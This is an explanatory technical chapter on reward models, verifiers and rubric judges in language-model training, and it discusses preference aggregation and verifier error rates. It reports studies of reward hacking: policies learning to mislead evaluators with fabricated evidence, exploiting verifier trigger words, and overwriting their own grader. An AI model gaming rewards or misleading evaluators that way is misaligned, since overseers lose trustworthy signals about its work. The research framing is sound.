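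Some learned features are harder to anticipate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to keep apologising, which inflated its reward, until the training run collapsed. The paper gives this as a single illustration, without measurements, and doesn't trace where the pattern came from. One plausible source is comparisons in which an apology was apt, for instance after a user had pointed out a mistake. A few thousand such pairs could teach a reward model to associate "sorry" with quality.

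### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model learns from comparisons, but it starts out as a language model and keeps some of the leanings it had. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. An earlier study had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

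The pattern held over 54 versions of the question. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher ("success", "skills"), and Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher ("friends", "love"). The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any reward modelling, with Llama giving relatively more probability to achievement words and Gemma to relationship words.

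To rule out other causes, the team trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed the same. In runs with varying amounts of data, closing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons. That was not enough when the team started from a third model family, Qwen. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed sharply, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

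This fits the fact that comparisons determine scores only on pairs like those that labellers saw. Few labellers compare "Love" with "Freedom", so on such questions the reward model relies on what its base model learned from billions of pages of text. One-word answers are an odd test, and Christian and colleagues trained only models of 2 and 3 billion parameters themselves. But the reward may change when a developer switches base models, even if the preference data stays the same.

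### When labellers choose the wrong answer

A reward model that reproduced the labellers' choices perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Random slips do limited harm, since they shrink the gap between two scores without reversing it, but systematic errors can reverse it. Suppose one answer is correct but plain, the other is wrong but persuasive, and 60% of labellers prefer the wrong one. Its fitted score will be 0.41 higher. A million more comparisons from the same people would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

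Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback teaches a model to exploit this weakness. They used two tasks with known right answers that people find hard to check in the time available. In the reading comprehension task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests. The team hired 35 evaluators for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with coding experience for the programming task. They paid evaluators more for correct judgements and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after training.

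For the reading task, the team trained the policy once against a reward model trained on human judgements of such arguments and once against a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they approximated one with a simple rule. A pilot study had found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

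| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model was presenting the same failures better, not choosing easier mistakes. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than guessing.

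The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent, and the fabricated quotations and statistics looked relevant. Faulty programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's, but its error was easy to spot.

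Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Evaluators put in as much effort after the model's training as before, using their full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the programs. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators did worse, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people did not drive the result. When the team trained on actual correctness instead, the model did get better at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem rather than the training algorithm.

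The design doesn't fully separate the labellers' errors from those of the reward model. The judgements behind the task-specific reward model came from people without a time limit, so some of the misleading style may have come from surface features that the reward model overvalued. The programming result separates the two better, because its reward explicitly copied the evaluators' habits. The policies had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more. Still, a developer who spot-checks outputs has much the same weakness as a labeller, and this fault is harder to notice than an apologetic or bloated style because it makes the policy look better.

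### When labellers want different things

People can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. A student from a low-income family may badly want a college-advice chatbot to mention Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students in financial need, while a richer student would find the mention slightly annoying. The dataset records only which answer each student chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who use this example in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), call such unrecorded differences hidden context. They ask what a single score means when the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to the choices of people who differ in this way.

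The answer comes from voting theory. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of people who choose response $a$ over response $b$, and $s_a$ the fitted score of $a$. Assume that every response has its own score, that people compare all pairs equally often, and that there is plenty of data. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(s_a - s_b) \;=\; \sum_{b \neq a} p_{ab}.$$

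The right-hand side adds up, for each rival of $a$, the share of people who prefer $a$ to that rival. This sum is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. If we add ½ to both sides, for an imaginary contest between $a$ and itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of a response's score, whichever response we choose as $a$. So one response scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

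Here is the chatbot example with invented numbers for how much each group values three answers. Answer A doesn't mention grants, B includes a paragraph on them, and C covers only grants.

| Group | Share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer students | 60% | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Poorer students | 40% | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Average value | | 4.0 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

If the dataset contains only A and B, and everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. Its score is therefore 0.41 higher than B's, and the policy learns to leave out the grants. Yet B is worth far more on average, because the poorer students gain eight points from it and the richer ones lose only one. The 0.41 gap would be the same if the poorer students gained 80 points.

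Having labellers compare A and B with C as well reverses the order of A and B. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, for a Borda count of 1.2. B loses to A but is preferred to C by everyone, so its count is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares scores B 0.31 above A, so it predicts that 42% of people would choose A over B, when 60% do. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head vote. In this case the failure happens to help, since B has the higher average value.

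In effect, the Borda count averages the share of alternatives that a response beats for each person, rather than the value each person puts on the response. That share stays between 0 and 1, so very strong feelings count for less than they would in an average of the values. C helped because the poorer students placed it between A and B, which made their preference look larger.

How consistently people choose can also reveal how strongly they feel. Suppose people choose with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, treating the table's values as scores. The richer students, whose scores for A and B differ by only one point, would then pick A over B just 73% of the time, and the poorer students would almost never pick A. A would win only 44% of the comparisons, and even a dataset without C would favour B. Whether comparisons undervalue a minority's strong preferences therefore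 depends on how consistently the majority picks the option it mildly prefers.

The theorem is an idealisation, because a real reward model shares parameters across billions of possible responses and labellers see only a tiny, uneven sample of pairs. The survey also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model produces new responses as training goes on.

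### Keeping the disagreement in the score

One remedy is to have the reward model return a distribution of scores for each response. The simplest version gives a mean and a variance. If A's score has mean $\mu_A$ and variance $v_A$, and likewise for B, then under normal distributions the predicted share of people who prefer A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}\right),$$

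where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training fits the means and variances to the recorded choices much as before. A wide distribution warns that people may be judging a response by different standards. The developer can then collect more data, have the chatbot ask the user a question, or optimise a low percentile of the distribution so that the policy avoids responses that some people would hate.

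The extra output takes little computation, but a single vote on a pair contains no direct evidence of disagreement, so the reward model has to infer the spread from patterns across many similar pairs. It still doesn't learn which users hold which view. Before training, the developer has to turn the distribution back into one number and decide how much weight to give its low end. A distribution also can't recover information that the comparisons never recorded. If the dataset contains only A and B and everyone chooses reliably, the votes are identical whether the poorer students gain eight points from B or half a point.

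Chakraborty and colleagues go further in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They prove an impossibility result for aligning a policy with diverse preferences through a single reward, and propose a separate reward model $r_k$ for each group $k$. The policy then maximises the expected reward of whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

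*MPO* (2025), which develops a way to mix policies with less computation, describes this as an egalitarian strategy. In the chatbot example, the worst-served group gets 1 from A, 5 from B and 2 from C, so B scores highest under this objective, as it does under the average.

The worst-group objective and the average can also favour different answers. Suppose 95% of users value a technical answer at 9 and a beginner's version at 5, while the other 5% value them at 4 and 5. The worst-group objective selects the beginner's version, so the 5% gain one point, the 95% lose four, and the average falls from 8.75 to 5. The method also requires a separate reward model for each group, each trained on less data. Developers must know which group each labeller belongs to or infer it from the labeller's choices, and dividing the groups further can always reveal one that is worse off.

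Bradley-Terry scores also have an arbitrary zero point. If one group's reward model scored everything 100 points higher, that group would never be the worst off, so its preferences would not affect the policy. The objective therefore depends on how score levels compare between groups, and the data do not contain this information. Developers have to set it by convention, for example by giving every group's scores the same mean on a common set of responses.

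These drawbacks partly support using a single averaged score. If people disagree and one system has to give them all the same answer, some won't get the answer they prefer, however many reward models are used. The impossibility result shows that one score can't fit every group, but neither can the policy that max-min training produces. Averaging at least has a principled defence. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a person with an equal chance of being anyone in society would rationally choose whatever made average welfare highest. Averaging also means developers don't have to sort people into groups.

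This argument is for averaging how much people benefit, but comparisons produce a Borda count. Someone could defend the Borda count because it caps each person's influence and so leaves little to gain from exaggerating. That would be a different argument, and anyone making it would have to accept that A's score relative to B's can depend on whether C is included.

The argument is also weaker for chatbots than for a law or a public building, because a chatbot need not give everyone the same answer. If a student mentions money worries, the prompt reveals the hidden context, and a reward model that receives the prompt can score the grant paragraph higher for that student without lowering its score for anyone else. When the prompt doesn't reveal the context, a better response can sometimes reduce the conflict. One sentence pointing to the grants would give the poorer students most of what they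 need and take the others a few seconds to read, but labellers can only choose that response if the policy has generated it.

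## Verifiable rewards and the errors of verifiers

A verifier avoids much of this disagreement by checking something that people rarely dispute. Rich and poor students may want different advice about grants, but they agree on how long a train journey takes. But the reward covers only the property that the verifier checks.

### What a verifier leaves out

A verifier that compares only final answers can reward a policy for invalid reasoning. A policy that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and receives the full reward, even though its method fails on almost every other fraction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that such a reward is a mistake only if the developer wanted valid reasoning as well as a right answer. The survey describes a logic benchmark that asks for a rule to explain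 some labelled examples, but its verifier tests only the predicted labels. Policies trained on the benchmark listed the labels instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

Similarly, a program can pass its tests but still fail on untested inputs or be too convoluted to maintain. Even a formal proof checker, which certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, doesn't check whether that statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. As in the train example, clarity needs a separate reward, such as a learned score.

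### Which way each kind of verifier errs

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct one that it rejects. Rule-based verifiers mostly produce false negatives. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. A checker may, for example, reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". The problem gets worse as policies improve, because stronger policies solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

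In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that another rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. (This isn't the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected.) The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer, followed by formatting and notation. A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

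Tests usually err by accepting incorrect programs, because a few inputs can't cover everything a program might do. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

Model-based verifiers use a language model to check whether the answer matches the reference. They can recognise unfamiliar phrasing, but they often accept wrong answers. When Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected, about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong, and it still rejected half of the correct ones.

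These tendencies have exceptions. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model used as a verifier that accepted only 2% of wrong responses but rejected 39% of correct ones. Tests that language models wrote for software repairs often rejected the correct repair. Errors can also come from the reference itself. About 11% of the official solutions in HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark, are faulty.

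### Random errors and Youden's index

The simplest assumption is that these errors are random, so a verifier rejects each correct response with one fixed probability and accepts each wrong response with another. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rate or Fate?* whether such errors only slow training or can also change its outcome.

Their answer depends on one number. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Youden's index is the difference between them:

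$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. A coin toss has $J = 0$, since it accepts right and wrong responses equally often. A verifier that accepts every wrong response and rejects every right one has $J = -1$.

To see how $J$ enters training, let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. The average reward is then

$$q = (1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR} + p\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{TPR} - Jp.$$

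Because each reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, GRPO gives a response with reward $r$ an advantage of $(r - q)/\sigma$. Correct responses earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR, so

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{\mathrm{TPR} - q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}.$$

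Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, then $J = 0.7$. When half of the policy's responses are wrong, the average reward is 0.55, $\sigma$ is 0.50 and the gap is 1.41. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2, so the signal is about 70% as strong.

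On a harder prompt, where the policy is wrong 90% of the time, the gap is 1.58, compared with 3.33 for a perfect verifier. Of all responses, 9% are correct and accepted and 18% are wrong and accepted, so two thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. Training still moves in the right direction, because a correct response has a 90% chance of a reward and a wrong one has only 20%.

Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for how the error probability changes over time, with $\eta$ as the learning rate:

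$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Every factor on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the outcome. When $J$ is positive, errors shrink towards zero, and verifier noise affects how fast the policy learns but not its final accuracy, which the paper calls "rate, not fate". The policy must sometimes be right at the start, or there are no correct answers to reinforce. When $J$ is zero, training has no systematic direction. When $J$ is negative, accuracy falls until the policy is always wrong.

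False negatives can slow training considerably near the end. Without them, the remaining errors eventually fall in proportion to $1/t^2$, so halving the errors takes about 1.4 times as much total training. With them, the errors fall only as $1/t$, and halving them takes twice as much. The rates differ because GRPO divides by $\sigma$. As the policy approaches perfection, a verifier without false negatives gives almost every response the same reward, so $\sigma$ shrinks and dividing by it magnifies the remaining signal. A verifier that still rejects 10% of correct responses keeps $\sigma$ near 0.3, so the magnification stops growing.

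The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python under artificial noise, and accuracy on new problems rose or fell according to the sign of $J$, as predicted. But real training runs are finite, and noise can lower the accuracy they reach. Two verifiers with the same $J$ can also give different results. Gupta and Joshi report that the same experiments at $J = 0.3$ ended with pass rates of 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise.

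Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that flipped the reward on a share of the questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, the rewards can be adjusted. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write $\rho_0$ for the false positive rate and $\rho_1$ for the false negative rate, and replace the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

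$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

The denominator is $J$. For the verifier above, $\rho_0$ is 0.2 and $\rho_1$ is 0.1, so an accepted response receives 1.14 and a rejected one receives −0.29. A correct response receives $0.9 \times 1.14 - 0.1 \times 0.29 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one receives $0.2 \times 1.14 - 0.8 \times 0.29 = 0$. These are the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

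With GRPO, the correction has no effect if the developer applies it before normalisation, because it only shifts and rescales the reward and normalisation cancels both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in the update in place of the normalised advantages. These values are noisy when $J$ is small, because the formula divides by $J$.

A second version, the forward correction, avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate. It gives accepted responses a weight of $\rho_1$ and rejected ones $\rho_1 - 1$, here 0.1 and −0.9. Correct responses then average zero and wrong ones −0.7, so on average the update still points in the right direction. To estimate $\rho_1$ during training, the team rechecked a random sample of rejected answers with Xu and colleagues' small verifier. With this estimate, the correction raised average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks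 by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based reward alone on four models.

In one harder test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. It always gave the same reward to the same text. $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format, which should have been enough for learning, yet uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the forward correction, average accuracy reached 31.9%.

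### Errors that the policy can learn

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, question the assumption that verifier errors are random. A policy can't predict random errors, but systematic errors depend on some property of the response, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. The team introduced both kinds of error into a verifier for simple arithmetic.

Each problem was a sum of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The answers are easy to check exactly, so the team could track the policy's real accuracy while training it on faulty rewards. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90% when the verifier made no errors.

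| Planted error | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips some rewards at random | Delay, if the rate is moderate |
| Rejects correct answers in a common notation | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse |

Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little lasting harm. The verifier that rejected English initially rejected nearly every correct answer. The smaller model then switched to Chinese, and the larger one repeated words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its output. After that, they could earn a reward only by getting the sum right, so they learned arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, whatever its form, the policy has nothing to learn from in that subject.

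False positives did more damage. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 85.6% with clean rewards, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The fall to 0.6% is especially hard to explain with the random-noise theory. A verifier that accepts anything containing a keyword still accepts every correct answer, so its true positive rate is 1 and $J$ can't drop below 0. The equation therefore never predicts falling accuracy for such a verifier.

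The equation goes wrong because it treats all wrong responses alike. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy works through the sum in 95% of its responses and gets 20% of those right, while in the other 5% it writes Python-like code with an invented result, which the verifier always accepts. At the start the verifier accepts only 6% of all wrong responses, so $J$ is 0.94 and the verifier looks excellent. But the average reward is 0.2 for working through the sum and 1 for writing code. Training therefore makes the policy write code more often until it stops doing the arithmetic, and the false positive rate climbs towards 100% while $J$ falls towards 0.

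"Certainly" did less harm because the policy could add it to an otherwise normal solution. Once every response contained the word, they all got the same reward and learning stopped, but nothing rewarded the policy for leaving out its working.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantages that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing a trigger. A trigger that was common at the start and appeared with worse answers led to collapse, while one that appeared with better answers usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers that appeared with worse answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them, so a low starting error rate sometimes protects training.

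It can also mislead. The team narrowed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse, probably because the policy learned to overshoot or undershoot. The experiments used one easy task and errors the team designed, so they show what can happen but not how often real verifiers cause it.

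With an exact check every tenth step, most training runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse took an exact check every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Better checkers and worse rewards

Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with a verifier whose faults had not been introduced deliberately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, checking answers either with rules alone or with rules plus a small language model that rechecked the answers the rules rejected. Average accuracy over six benchmarks reached 55.0% with rules alone and 57.3% with an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model added.

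The team then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers, the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%. But it was worse as a reward: the policy's best average was 55.6%, and after about 450 training iterations the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same responses fell steeply. Model-based verifiers can accept empty answers, and a test set of ordinary answers won't reveal this fault.

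A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning first was much more reliable. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives the policy more to manipulate. The run used only one verifier of this kind, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

The bigger problem with rule-based verifiers is wasted training. Xu and colleagues found that early in training, the rules marked all eight responses wrong for 50% of prompts, though all eight were actually wrong for only 35%. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt whose responses are all marked wrong. Their remedy, TinyV, is a small model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject and adds about 6% overhead to training. It raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another.

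Much of that gain came from a new benchmark of answers that are hard to check, where accuracy rose by 10 and 6 points. The average gains across the other three benchmarks were about 0.2 and 1.6 points. The improvement is still useful if the developer cares about hard-to-check answers, but it isn't strong evidence that repairing false negatives makes a policy much better at mathematics in general.

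### Leaky tests in practice

For code, the concern is false positives, and a real test suite can be used to check the findings of the arithmetic experiments. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A second group of runs used the same tasks but based rewards on a newer suite with about 105 tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, choosing the analysis and the size of difference that would count as harmful before there was any data.

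After 400 steps, the model trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems than the model trained on the weaker tests. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set. The weaker tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the extra reward didn't reflect better performance on new problems.

Some of that extra reward went to correct programs, because the stricter tests also have faults. Zhang therefore checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the stricter tests and found that 47.6% contained real bugs. This check was exploratory and the estimate is uncertain (36% to 61%), but the share was also large in two other model families.

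Rewarding buggy code did little harm because the untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of rewards going to false positives hardly changed during training. When correct and buggy programs in the same group both passed, they got the same advantage, so the reward didn't favour the bugs. There was also no sign of a trick that worked across tasks, as "python" did in the arithmetic experiments. On the task where buggy programs earned the most rewards, all 55 wrong programs were different. However, in about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the stricter tests, so all the positive updates went to false positives. These were also short runs with small models, and a more capable model might find a shortcut that these missed.

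Developers can also find weak tests with Zhang's sampling method, which takes little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. Tasks with higher counts tended to be the ones where false positives later earned rewards (rank correlation 0.80).

Deliberate exploits are a separate problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy could overwrite the program that graded it. The policy eventually did this in 99.9% of its responses and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

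Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues which found that a model that learns to hack its reward can become broadly misaligned and act against its developers' intentions even in situations unrelated to the original exploit. Zhang believes this spread depends on the behaviour resembling cheating. The buggy MBPP programs read like honest attempts, so they may not carry the same risk, but Zhang's experiment didn't test this.

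### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Developers usually judge a reward by whether the trained model does better on a benchmark. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed that this test can be badly misleading, because a model can improve even when its rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

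A random reward accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so $J$ is 0 and the policy should have learned nothing. This was roughly true of other model families, as Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

One explanation is that the training algorithm itself is biased. PPO and GRPO cap how far a token's probability can move in one update, often at 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the cap only limits how far it can fall. When rewards are random, likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, and the policy does more of what it already did. For Qwen, that included reasoning in code, which happens to work well on these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped training under random rewards mostly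 changes how varied the policy's output is.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points instead to contamination, meaning that the model's original training data included benchmark problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, and traces this change to particular layers.

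Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Some researchers think the bias from the cap is too small to explain the gains, and have found improvements outside the Qwen family. Whatever the cause, a higher score doesn't prove that the policy learned anything from the verifier. To show that, a developer needs a comparison run with random rewards and a benchmark newer than the model's training data.

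## Rubrics scored by a language model

Verifiers work only when there is something definite to check. If a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a two-year-old's fever, many different answers would be good, and no verifier can separate them from the bad ones. A language model can try to do this by answering several yes-or-no questions from a rubric about each response.

### The weighted score

Some criteria describe what a response should contain, and others describe what it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that handles both. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, which is negative for something undesirable, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the response and 0 if it doesn't. Then

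$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A response earns a negative criterion's points when it does not fit the criterion's description. Here is an invented rubric for the fever question, with the judge's verdicts on two responses.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names symptoms that need urgent care | +5 | Yes | Yes |
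| Advises giving plenty of fluids | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the medicine dose depends on the child's weight | +3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which can cause a dangerous illness in children | −5 | No | Yes |

Response A earns $(5+2+5)/15 = 0.80$ and Response B earns $(5+2+3+0)/15 = 0.67$. An empty response would get 0.33, just for not recommending aspirin.

HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts the negative points instead and divides by the positive points alone. That gives scores of 0.70, 0.50 and 0. For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a rescaling, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both. The choice of formula matters only when someone averages or compares scores across prompts.

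*Rubrics as Rewards* used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Larger language models used reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts. They labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The pitfalls had positive wording, such as "avoids misinformation", so they didn't need negative weights. GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen model's responses against the rubrics.

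Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10 worked best, although a fixed weighted sum is easier to interpret. Compared with a judge without a rubric, this method raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7%. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well.

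Part of the gain depends on the reference answers. In a separate experiment on HealthBench prompts, a policy trained with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer scored 23.9%. Giving the judge only a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it only a rubric raised it to 32.0%. With a rubric that a model had written from a reference answer, the policy scored 35.9%, about the same as with the physicians' rubrics (34.8%). For prompts without reference answers, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes one method that extracts a checklist from the user's instruction and another that assembles criteria from web pages.

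In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses. The reported gains could therefore include some responses that exploited its errors.

### Credits that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this kind of exploitation by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one that costs much more to run (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics but was not used in training. Any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward therefore comes from how the judges apply the criteria.

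The exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects. Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. Let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 for such a new credit on criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, and let $U_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Weighting each criterion as in the reward gives

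$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, U_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}.$$

If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 50 points and all three panel members reject the credit for 20 of those points, the rate is 40%. Credit that only two members reject still counts as valid, so the measure is conservative.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
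|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

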